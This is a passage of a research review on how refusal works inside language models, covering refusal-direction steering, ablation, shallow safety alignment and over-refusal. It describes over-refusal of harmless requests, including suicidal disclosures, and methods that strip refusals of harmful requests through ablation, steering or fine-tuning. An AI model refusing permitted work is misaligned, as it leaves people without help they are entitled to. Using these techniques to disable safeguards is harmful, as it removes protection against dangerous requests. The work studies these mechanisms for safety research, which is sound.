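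The table gives the strength of the push as a multiple of the hidden state's typical length. Positive values push towards refusal and negative values away from it.

| Original response | Outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Refusal opener | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Refusal opener | 0% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
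| Refusal | Refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Refusal opener | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct | Correct answer | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
| Correct | Wrong answer | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

On the questions that Qwen had got wrong, a strong push produced a refusal opener 97 to 100 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the responses became refusals. Most of the others went on to answer. For example, Qwen originally said that Luis Llosa directed the film *Emilia Pérez*. After the push, its response began with the refusal opener "As of 2024" but then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Both answers are wrong, because the director is Jacques Audiard.

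On the questions that Qwen had answered correctly, the strongest push made every response open with refusal wording, but 53 percent still contained the right answer. Another 33 percent became wrong, so the opener did reduce accuracy.

When Kazei pushed Qwen further toward refusal, all the refusals remained refusals. This was expected, since Kazei had chosen these questions because Qwen refused them, and the responses already had refusal openers. The strongest push away from refusal removed every refusal opener and turned 77 percent of the refusals into wrong answers. A weaker push also changed Qwen's response to a question about the 2024 Golden Lion. Qwen had originally written that there was no official announcement, but after the push it gave dates for the Venice Film Festival and began to describe the award. Very few of the refusals became correct answers, so they were not preventing correct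 answers that Qwen could otherwise have given.

The direction of the push mattered as well as its strength. When Kazei pushed at strengths up to 0.9 along random directions, or along a probe trained on shuffled labels, at most 13 percent of the originally wrong responses became refusals.

### Forcing the word itself

Kazei then made "As" the first word of the response without editing the hidden states. Qwen refused 11 of the 30 questions it had originally got wrong (37 percent). Forcing "No" instead led to refusals on 27 percent, and two other responses became correct. Changing the hidden state and changing the text both produced refusals about a third of the time.

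Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the response opens, while whether the fact is present determines what follows. The experiments support the claim about the opening well. In Qwen, however, the match between the two methods partly follows from the design. Kazei applied the push after the last layer, where later tokens can't attend to it, so it could affect the rest of the response only through the choice of first word. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a refusal opener alone and doesn't show whether a push in an earlier layer would produce refusals that last.

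The sample is also small. With 30 questions, an observed rate of 30 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 48 percent, so the methods could still differ. Qwen also graded the steered responses, although a Claude model that regraded 60 of them without seeing Qwen's labels agreed on 85 percent.

The same opener leads to refusal every time in one group but only a third of the time in another. This is likely because, when Qwen refuses unprompted, something about the question favours both the opener and the rest of the refusal, while a push or a forced word supplies only the opener.

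### The opener feature and the apology feature

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to break Qwen's refusal direction into features. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, 50 of which are active in any one state. One feature makes the word "as" more likely. It was active before every refusal, but also before 49 percent of wrong answers. When Kazei added this feature's direction to the hidden state, at about half the hidden state's length, the most probable first token became a refusal opener on all 30 of the wrong-answer questions tested, up from none, but again only about 30 percent of responses became refusals.

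Another feature favours "Sorry" and "Oops". It was active before 97 percent of refusals, but those refusals did not use the words it favours. When Kazei pushed the model along this feature at two strengths, none of the 60 responses opened with an apology. At the higher strength, 13 of 30 opened with "There". So a feature can look like an apology and be active before nearly every refusal without making the model open with one.

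These labels are approximate because the autoencoder comes from the base version of Qwen, before its training as an assistant, and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. Kazei showed that the "as" feature produces the refusal opener, but did not show this for any other feature in the refusal direction.

### Gemma and Llama

One push turned 87 percent of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers into refusals, but it was about six times as long as the hidden state it was added to, so the result is weak evidence that Gemma follows its openers much more closely. Even larger pushes produced fewer refusals, and some responses to strong pushes in the opposite direction began with garbled foreign words. With pushes 0.31 and 0.92 times the state's length, Gemma refused 30 and 40 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 20 percent for random directions.

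The Gemma results are more moderate than Qwen's, but they cover a case that Qwen's could not, in which later tokens could draw on the changed state directly because Kazei steered at layer 19 of 26. Most responses still didn't become refusals.

Llama 3.2 3B produced the mismatch without any steering. It gave 12 wrong answers about recent events, which were only about 2 percent of its failures on such questions. All 12 opened with refusal wording such as "I'm not aware of", then continued with something like "However, I can tell you that".

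All of these refusals concern missing knowledge, and the models have at most 3 billion parameters. Kazei did not test whether the direction matches the one for refusing dangerous requests.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

The first words of a response can have a much stronger effect than "As" had in Kazei's experiments. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which have had no safety training, and supplied the opening words of each response.

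| Supplied opener | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Qi and colleagues counted harmful responses, so a rambling or useless response counted as safe, whereas Kazei counted responses that a judge recognised as refusals. The two studies also used different requests. The wording of the opener probably still explains part of the gap, because answers often begin with "As", but few could naturally follow "I apologize, but I cannot".

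Since base models already know how to continue a refusal, safety training can achieve a lot by changing only how a response starts. Qi and colleagues looked for this by comparing safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

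Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If only two tokens were possible and training moved their probabilities from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be about 1.76. If training changed nothing, it would be 0. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

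In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) later suggested that this arises from the way models learn. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example responses, each training step raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a refusal, the correction is 0.99. If it gives the tenth word of the refusal a probability of 0.99, the correction is 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from that word.

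Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument by assuming that later tokens become almost certain. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe it as reaching around 0.5. In the example above, a probability of 0.5 would only halve the correction. The argument therefore explains why training favours the opener, but not why it would leave later tokens completely unchanged.

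There are other likely causes. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that people usually put a refusal at the start of a response, so the training examples do too, and that common training methods penalise large departures from the original model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. Refusal can also be taught without a stock statement, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests training responses that give only the reasons for refusing.

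This pattern is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text well beyond the opening words. On its measure, average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the early influence but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision about it.

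A model whose wording depends on the first few tokens may still carry a safety signal later in the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal persists throughout generation but is hard to detect at ordinary tokens. It becomes clear when researchers insert the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. So even if a probe finds little at the tenth word of an answer, the signal may be recoverable at another position.

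### Sampling can change the opener

Greedy decoding gives the same opener every time, but chatbots often draw tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the probability $p_i$ of each token becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the opener "I'm" has a probability of 0.9 and "Here" has 0.1. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.75 and 0.25, so "Here" appears two and a half times as often.

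In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on seven models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts and compared each model's greedy response with ten random samples at each of three temperatures. When the greedy response was a refusal, an average of 91.9 percent of the samples at a temperature of 2 were also refusals.

Raising the sampling temperature changed how Qwen2.5-7B worded its refusals much more than how often it refused. Howard and colleagues classified the model's sampled responses to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the share that opened with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5 to 47.3 percent, while the share that refused in any way fell only from about 96 to 93 percent. Many samples refused in less standard ways, for instance by opening with "I'm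 here to" or "I would advise against". A detector that checks only for stock openers would therefore greatly overestimate the drop in refusals.

A refusal's opening words can also affect internal measurements. In Qwen2.5-7B, one late-layer feature associated with refusal was active at 56 percent of the first four token positions when a sample repeated the greedy refusal opening, but at only 26 percent when the sample opened with a different known refusal phrase. A weak reading from such a feature may therefore mean that the refusal is worded unusually.

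A reading taken before the first word avoids this problem. In all seven models, a linear classifier at the last prompt token predicted whether the greedy response would be a refusal. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random refused prompt above a random answered one, was at least 0.992. The prompts included both harmful and harmless requests, so part of this accuracy may come from recognising harm. Howard and colleagues also found that in 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, the word "sorry" became the leading prediction only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. They caution that this doesn't show where the model decides to refuse.

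Their remedy for lost refusals is to have the model begin a response with greedy decoding. If the response opens with a known refusal phrase and continues to match it, the program returns that response. Otherwise, the program discards it and samples a new one. At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3 percent.

The method also gives a rough idea of how often models open with a refusal phrase and then answer. The check let through at least 98.1 percent of the responses that a panel of judge models had classified as non-refusals, so no more than about 2 percent of them opened with a phrase on the list. The share that opened with any refusal phrase could be higher, because Howard and colleagues added a new phrase only if at least 98 percent of the responses that opened with it were refusals.

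The opposite order, in which a response opens as if complying and then declines, was rarer still, occurring in 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals (0.36 percent). In a typical case, the model offers to help with creative writing and then says it cannot write fake reviews. The decline began a median of 22 tokens into the response, and in 29 of the 31 cases it came before any of the requested content. Responses stopped at 128 tokens, so the count misses any later declines.

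### Disclaimers before full answers

Some responses only appear to contradict themselves. If a user asks how long a cold lasts, a model might write "I am not a doctor, but most colds clear up within ten days." The disclaimer is true, and it doesn't imply that the model will withhold an answer. Li and colleagues list "I am not a doctor" and "I am just an AI" among the phrases that models use around refusals, but such phrases also introduce helpful answers.

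A response contradicts itself only if it refuses and answers the same request. The grading instructions in *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of steering models towards constructive alternatives, give the harmless example of a response that claims killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. By contrast, Li and colleagues describe a model that says it can't help the user hack into an account and then lists steps for securing the user's own account. This isn't a contradiction, because the model still withholds what the user asked for.

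These studies don't show whether a model has an internal refusal signal when it gives a disclaimer and then a full answer. Neither Kazei nor Howard and colleagues report separate readings for such responses, and Li and colleagues classify only text. The nearest evidence is Kazei's test of forced openers, in which about half of Qwen's correct answers stayed correct after an opener such as "As of". But because the experimenter supplied the opener, the results don't show the hidden states when a model adds a disclaimer by itself. A direct test would compare plain answers, answers with disclaimers, and refusals to similar questions, measuring the hidden states before the first word and after the disclaimer.

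## Can refusal wording appear without the usual internal signs?

When a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, its wording suggests that it has classified the request as dangerous, but its hidden states may group the request with harmless ones. In that case, the usual refusal signal may be present or absent.

Several small models refuse requests whose hidden states cluster with those of harmless requests. There is much less evidence of refusals without a refusal signal, and most of it comes from models that researchers have edited.

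### Readings at two tokens

Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B refused 96 percent of harmful requests when the chat template was complete, but only 58.9 percent when they left out the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. The rate fell from 100 to 85.3 percent for Llama 2 7B and from 98 to 81.3 percent for Qwen2 7B. The requests were the same in both conditions, which suggests that part of what produces a refusal happens at the template tokens.

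This is why they compared readings from the end of the instruction and the end of the template. At each position and layer, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model had refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it had answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they were closer to:

$$s^l(h) = \cos\left(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h,\ \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

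Here $h$ is the prompt's hidden state at layer $l$, and each $\mu^l$ is one of the averages. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful requests. Suppose that at the end of the instruction, a prompt has a cosine of 0.5 with the refused harmful average and 0.7 with the harmless average, which gives a score of −0.2. At the end of the template, a few tokens later, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, which gives a score of 0.2. The prompt is therefore closer to the harmless requests at the first position and to the refused harmful ones at the second.

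Harmless prompts that a model refuses show what each position measures, because a reading that tracks harm should be low for them and a reading that tracks refusal should be high. Zhao and colleagues took such prompts from XSTest. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a way of trading on the stock market, and how to "sever" one's employment with a company.

The average scores fitted this in all three models: they were negative at the first position and positive at the second. The positive scores appeared only in later layers in Llama 2, but early in the other two. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens. The last token of the instruction was the only one where prompts grouped by harm in all three models, both for over-refused prompts and for harmful requests that the models had answered.

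So these over-refusals show the internal signal that usually precedes a refusal, but lack the usual harm signal that would justify one.

### How reliable is a harmless reading?

Zhao and colleagues averaged the score at the end of the instruction over all layers and used the result as a harm detector, which they call Latent Guard. It classifies a prompt as harmless if the average is negative.

| Model | Over-refused harmless prompts classified as harmless | Accepted harmful prompts classified as harmful |
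|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

A detector that called everything harmless would get 100 percent in the first column and 0 percent in the second, so neither column is very informative alone. In Llama 2, the reading separates the two groups very well. In Qwen2, it classifies 91.6 percent of the over-refused prompts as harmless, but also 45.4 percent of the harmful prompts that the model answered. The reading is still informative, but a harmless reading for a single prompt in Qwen2 or Llama 3 is weak evidence that the model has no signal of harm.

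The detector's accuracy also depends on the kinds of harm in its examples. On texts that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5 percent of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added examples of that kind to its harmful average, it caught 94.1 percent. The hidden states already contained the information needed to detect this content, but the original average didn't capture it.

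In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.89. In their steering tests, steering against that harmfulness direction made the model call every hateful or violent test request harmless, but steering against the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32 percent. A model could therefore represent one kind of harm while scoring low on a general harmfulness direction.

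The phrasing of the prompts may matter too. Many of the harmful requests are commands, such as "create a guide", while XSTest prompts are often questions. The accepted harmless requests also included XSTest prompts. Over-refused prompts may therefore look harmless at the end of the instruction partly because they are phrased like the harmless examples. Phrasing is unlikely to explain why the same prompts group with refused requests a few tokens later.

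Zhao and colleagues also identified refusals by matching stock phrases, so the model may have helped with some prompts they counted as over-refused.

### Steering harm and refusal separately

The difference between the two averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that these directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because the directions come from different tokens, and hidden states can differ between tokens for many reasons.

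Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token, so harmfulness and refusal seem to be separate in this model too. But when both directions came from the end of the instruction, their cosine was 0.977, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to overlap between the sets of prompts used to compute them. The low cosine is therefore weaker evidence of separation than the over-refused prompts, on which a harmfulness signal should be low and a refusal signal high.

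Steering provides a better test. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 percent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Since both directions can produce refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would produce different words.

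In the reply inversion task, the model reads a user's instruction, followed by a question about whether following it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. One of the harmless instructions asks how to kill the lights in a room, so the correct answer is "No".

If a direction carries a judgement of harm, adding it should change the answer for a harmless instruction from "No" to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction did this for many instructions, while the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The usual answer for harmful instructions is "Certainly". Steering away from harm changed it to "No", but steering away from refusal did not. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement, and that the refusal direction mostly carries surface cues for refusing.

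The conclusion about harm is better supported than the one about refusal. Zhao and colleagues count "No" as a refusal token, but a model that says "No" in this task is answering rather than declining. When they steered harmless instructions away from refusal, the answer tended to become "Certainly", although the instructions were no more harmful. The refusal direction may partly control whether a response starts with a negative or an affirmative word. That would fit its effect on refusal openers, but it would make the task a poor test of whether the direction represents a decision to decline.

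Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt because it had almost no effect when they left out the template tokens. They also had to reword the question for different models, since some ignored it and responded to the instruction instead.

A later attempt to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson steered models along a harmfulness direction, which changed 33 percent of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23 percent in a first test on Llama 3.1 8B. Any vector can disrupt a model if it is long enough, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison. In the second test, the harmfulness direction changed none of the answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". This doesn't refute the result from Zhao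 and colleagues, who used an older Llama model, but it leaves the causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction stronger in Qwen models than in Llama models.

### Fine-tuning that removes refusals but not the harm reading

Training can also affect refusal and harmfulness scores differently. Zhao and colleagues steered models away from refusal to get compliant responses to harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 of these examples. The fine-tuned models began to comply with harmful requests that weren't in the training set, but their harmfulness scores for those requests barely changed, regardless of the number of training examples.

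The model also still had a refusal direction after training. Zhao and colleagues computed a new direction at the end of the template, pointing from harmless requests that the model answered to harmful requests that it now answered. Adding this direction to harmless requests still caused many refusals, although the effect weakened slightly with more training.

In this experiment, the model's hidden states still represent the request as harmful but the refusal wording disappears, which is the reverse of over-refusal. Together, the two cases make it hard to treat refusal as a direct measure of how harmful a request is in the model's internal representation. The fine-tuning was narrow, though, and Zhao and colleagues say their results may not hold for larger models.

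### Refusals on moral grounds

Some refusals are worded as moral objections, which suggests that the model has made a moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on the same information as moral judgement, mainly in OLMo-3 7B, an open-weight model from the research institute Ai2.

The test used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request to the other and measured how much the refusal reading changed. The copied part lay within a moral subspace, a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. A parallel test measured a reading that predicts the model's moral judgements.

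| Moral directions copied | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying a single harmfulness direction produced 33 percent of the full effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and on other information outside the moral subspace. Even if the model writes that something is wrong when it refuses, the refusal may depend little on the directions that drive its moral judgements.

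The refusal results come from 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. The pattern also varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral subspace carried 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement, so that model's refusals depend much more broadly on moral information. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive.

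### How refusal wording attaches to surface cues

If a model refuses a request that its hidden states group with harmless ones, something else must cause the refusal. One explanation is the training data. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim split each refusal in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They trained base models on different combinations of the two, using the same 256 safety-related requests each time, plus 1,024 ordinary instructions.

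In the clearest example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on statements and reasons responded to "How do I blow up a balloon?" with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". A version trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Both versions refused to explain how to blow up a house.

The table shows how often five versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmless XSTest prompts and with harmful prompts from another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct.

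| Safety responses used in training | Compliance with harmless prompts | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reasons | 55% | 2% |

Removing the refusal statement nearly doubled compliance with harmless prompts but also slightly raised compliance with harmful ones. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern, with compliance on XSTest rising from 49 to 75 percent. When Kim and Kim instead moved the statement from the beginning of the training responses to the end, Llama's compliance with harmless prompts rose from 39 to 60 percent.

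The result for "Thank you for asking!" is surprising because the phrase doesn't refuse anything. Since it began every safety response, it may have worked like "I'm sorry". A model can learn to begin with a fixed phrase whenever a request looks risky, and a list of reasons not to help usually follows. Varying the refusal statement reduced over-refusal, which fits this explanation. Over-refusal may therefore come less from the meaning of the apology than from starting every safety response the same way.

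To find out what triggers the habit, Kim and Kim measured how evenly each model spread its probabilities across possible first tokens. They then found which words in the prompt most influenced this measure, and sorted them by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. For the model trained on reasons alone, the influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases. For the model trained on statements and reasons, they did so in only 7, while the influence came from a risky word in 48 and from words with little meaning in 24. These counts depend on the researchers' judgement about which words carry the meaning.

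They also tried to attach refusals to particular words. They trained five models, each with a different keyword ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The refusal statement appeared only in training responses to requests containing that keyword, and the other safety responses gave only reasons. They then tested every model on 50 harmless prompts for each keyword.

| Keyword in the test prompts | Compliance after training on reasons only | Compliance when the statement was tied to this keyword | Compliance when it was tied to another keyword |
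|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

Compliance fell most for "money", by 24 percentage points, but only 6 of those points, or 3 of the 50 prompts, are specific to that keyword, because compliance also fell by 18 points when the refusal statement was tied to a different keyword. The result for "shoot" is more convincing, because compliance fell by 16 points for the targeted model and not at all for the others. Each keyword appeared in only about 51 training requests, and with 50 test prompts, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the targeted model complied least for all five keywords, which would be unlikely if the keyword made no difference.

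The habit doesn't require fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few example conversations in the prompt of a base Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 52 percent of harmless XSTest prompts when the example refusals contained a statement and reasons, and with 81 percent when they contained only reasons.

These experiments explain how refusal wording can depend on a word such as "kill", regardless of the rest of the request. They don't measure a harmfulness or refusal direction, so they can't show whether the over-refusals have the internal pattern that Zhao and colleagues found.

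### Over-refusals with a refusal signal

Over-refusal can have serious consequences when people disclose suicidal thoughts, because they are usually looking for support and a refusal can leave them without it. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to such messages in *Risk and Refusal*. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused or deflected between 20.9 and 28.4 percent of them, depending on the dataset, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for between 9.5 and 18.9 percent.

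The researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. Readings on this direction still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama. In these cases the refusal wording and the refusal signal agreed, although the user had asked for nothing harmful.

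This supports the finding that over-refusals have the usual refusal signal. It doesn't show whether the models represented the messages as harmful, because the refusal direction came from prompts in which harm and refusal nearly always occurred together. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal direction can contribute to a refusal even if the model hasn't represented the message as a harmful request.

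After ablation removed the signal, the models engaged with far more of the disclosures, but in five of six comparisons a larger share of their responses had at least one problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. For Phi-4-mini's responses to Reddit posts, the share rose from 44.7 to 71.4 percent.

### Refusals ordered by an instruction

A model may also refuse because someone has told it to. Suppose a shoe shop instructs its assistant, in the system prompt, to decline any question that isn't about shoes. If a customer asks how long to boil an egg, the assistant should say "I can't help with that", even though the request is harmless and the model could answer it.

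It is unclear whether such a refusal has the usual internal signal. The instruction could raise the reading on the refusal direction, which would then produce the refusal phrase. Or the model could follow the instruction as it would any request for particular wording. Arditi and colleagues' Llama 3 8B could still write a refusal sentence on request after they ablated the refusal direction.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They gave three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. Without an added instruction, the models refused 13.9 to 34.7 percent of the questions. An instruction to refuse requests that "should not be answered" raised these rates by 18.4 to 41.4 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after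 the question.

An instruction about safety can increase refusals that don't mention safety. One such instruction told the models to refuse only dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, but putting this instruction before the question raised the number of refusals from the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, from 125 to 244. Only 12 of the 244 mentioned safety, and most of the others cited insufficient evidence in the image.

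Suresh and colleagues also computed a direction from questions that each model had refused or answered without added instructions. Adding this direction raised the refusal rate by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points under every instruction they tried, so it still affects models that have been told when to refuse. But this doesn't show how high the reading is when an instruction alone causes the refusal.

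Goel and colleagues tested the opposite kind of instruction, guidance written with clinicians on how to respond supportively to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Adding it to the prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's refusal reading by about 2 to 4 standard deviations. On the Reddit posts, which they had selected to include many refusals, shifting the hidden states by the same amount without the guidance lowered refusals from 35.3 to 15.2 percent. When they kept the guidance but reversed the shift, refusals rose from 1.7 to 10.5 percent.

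In Phi-4-mini, an instruction to engage works partly through the refusal direction, and an instruction to refuse might too. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is weaker, because random shifts of the same size reduced refusals about as much, and reversing the shift didn't bring refusals back.

No known study directly measures the refusal signal when a model refuses because it was told to. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt that made models refuse everything, but they used it to test their method for finding a refusal direction. A simple experiment would be to give a model the same harmless questions with and without an instruction to refuse, and compare the refusal signal at the end of the template. Researchers could then ablate the refusal direction and see whether the model still refuses when told to. They would need to check more than one direction, because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis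 of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that refusals for safety and refusals from ignorance overlap only partly.

### Refusals that survive ablation

Ablation sets the reading on one refusal direction to zero, so researchers don't have to search for cases where that signal is absent. Any refusal that remains has happened without it.

Goel and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models' activations after every layer and at every token. Phi-4-mini's refusals of harmful requests fell from 95 to 12 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87 to 2 percent. Removing a random direction made little difference. Phi-4-mini's remaining refusals therefore occurred with no signal along the refusal direction.

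Its responses to disclosures of suicidal thoughts also changed in form. In samples the researchers had selected to include many refusals, explicit refusals fell to 0.7 percent or less. In a further 9 to 18 percent of responses, the model still didn't engage with the person and might, for instance, only refer them elsewhere or state its own limits. A statement such as "I'm only an AI" is refusal wording in a broad sense, but the published figures don't show how many of these responses contained such a statement.

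Phi-4-mini's remaining refusals may depend on other directions that the ablation did not remove, as many of Gemma's refusals seemed to in Joad and colleagues' tests.

The method of ablation also affects how many refusals survive. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of a single layer so that it could no longer write along the refusal direction. This eliminated refusals of harmful requests in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only reduced them from 90 to 47.5 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The other layers could still write along the direction, so the remaining refusals may have had the usual signal. Goel and colleagues removed the direction after every layer of the same Llama model and got a much lower refusal rate, which makes this more likely, although the two studies used different prompts and directions.

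In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3's hidden states at every token, but only after layer 16. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78 percent. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and stopped refusing 17 others. Removing any of five random directions instead changed no decisions.

One possible explanation is that zero isn't always a low reading. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden states of accepted requests had an average cosine of −0.14 with the refusal direction. Setting a negative reading to zero moves the hidden state towards refusal. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't test this explanation, but the result is a reason to compare a reading with those of ordinary refused and accepted requests in the same model before calling the signal absent.

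### Refusal messages from outside the model

Some refusal messages don't come from the main model. Zhao and colleagues describe guard models that screen a user's request before the main model responds. If the guard flags the request, the system can stop the main model from processing it or change the main model's output.

If a guard model blocks a request before the main model processes it, the system may display a prepared message such as "I can't help with that". The main model then has no hidden states for that request, so there is no refusal signal to measure. The guard model has hidden states, but it is a classifier that decides whether text is safe, and a refusal direction from the main model wouldn't apply to them.

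If the system lets the main model respond and then replaces the response, the hidden states exist but may have little to do with the message the user sees. The user would see the same message whether the model had refused or had written a complete answer with no sign of refusal. Kazei's forced openers are a milder example.

Zhao and colleagues mention these systems only as background and don't measure the main model's internal state when one intervenes. An observer with access to the system could compare the displayed message with the main model's original output, then take the usual internal readings. Someone who sees only the chat window can't tell whether the model wrote the refusal, so they shouldn't treat it as evidence about the model's hidden states.

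## Can a model register a reason to refuse and still answer?

A model that answers a question it should have declined may have failed in one of two ways. In an encoding failure, its hidden states never distinguish the question from an ordinary one, so nothing triggers a refusal. In a routing failure, the hidden states do distinguish it, but that information doesn't reach the computation that would make the model decline. Du and Hu argue that models which give a value for the cotangent of −540 degrees have a routing failure.

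### Questions with no valid answer

Du and Hu built 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of questions about Python code. Both questions in a pair use the same operation, but only one has an answer. For example, one category contrasts ordinary divisions with divisions by zero, and another contrasts matrices that have an inverse with matrices that don't. The answerable and unanswerable questions were about equally long, so a probe couldn't use length to tell them apart.

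They looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates unanswerable from answerable questions just before the model starts to respond. They first removed the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable questions varied most, because these mainly reflect topic and phrasing. They then took the difference between the average states for unanswerable and answerable questions. Across 11 models, this direction separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.939.

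The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. In an earlier set of eight models, the direction picked out divergent series perfectly, but for matrices with no inverse its AUROC ranged from 0.55, close to chance, to 0.96. Finding that a matrix has no inverse takes a calculation, whereas a division by zero is visible from a single symbol. For undefined trigonometric values, the category that includes the cotangent example, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. Some wrong answers of this kind may therefore be encoding failures.

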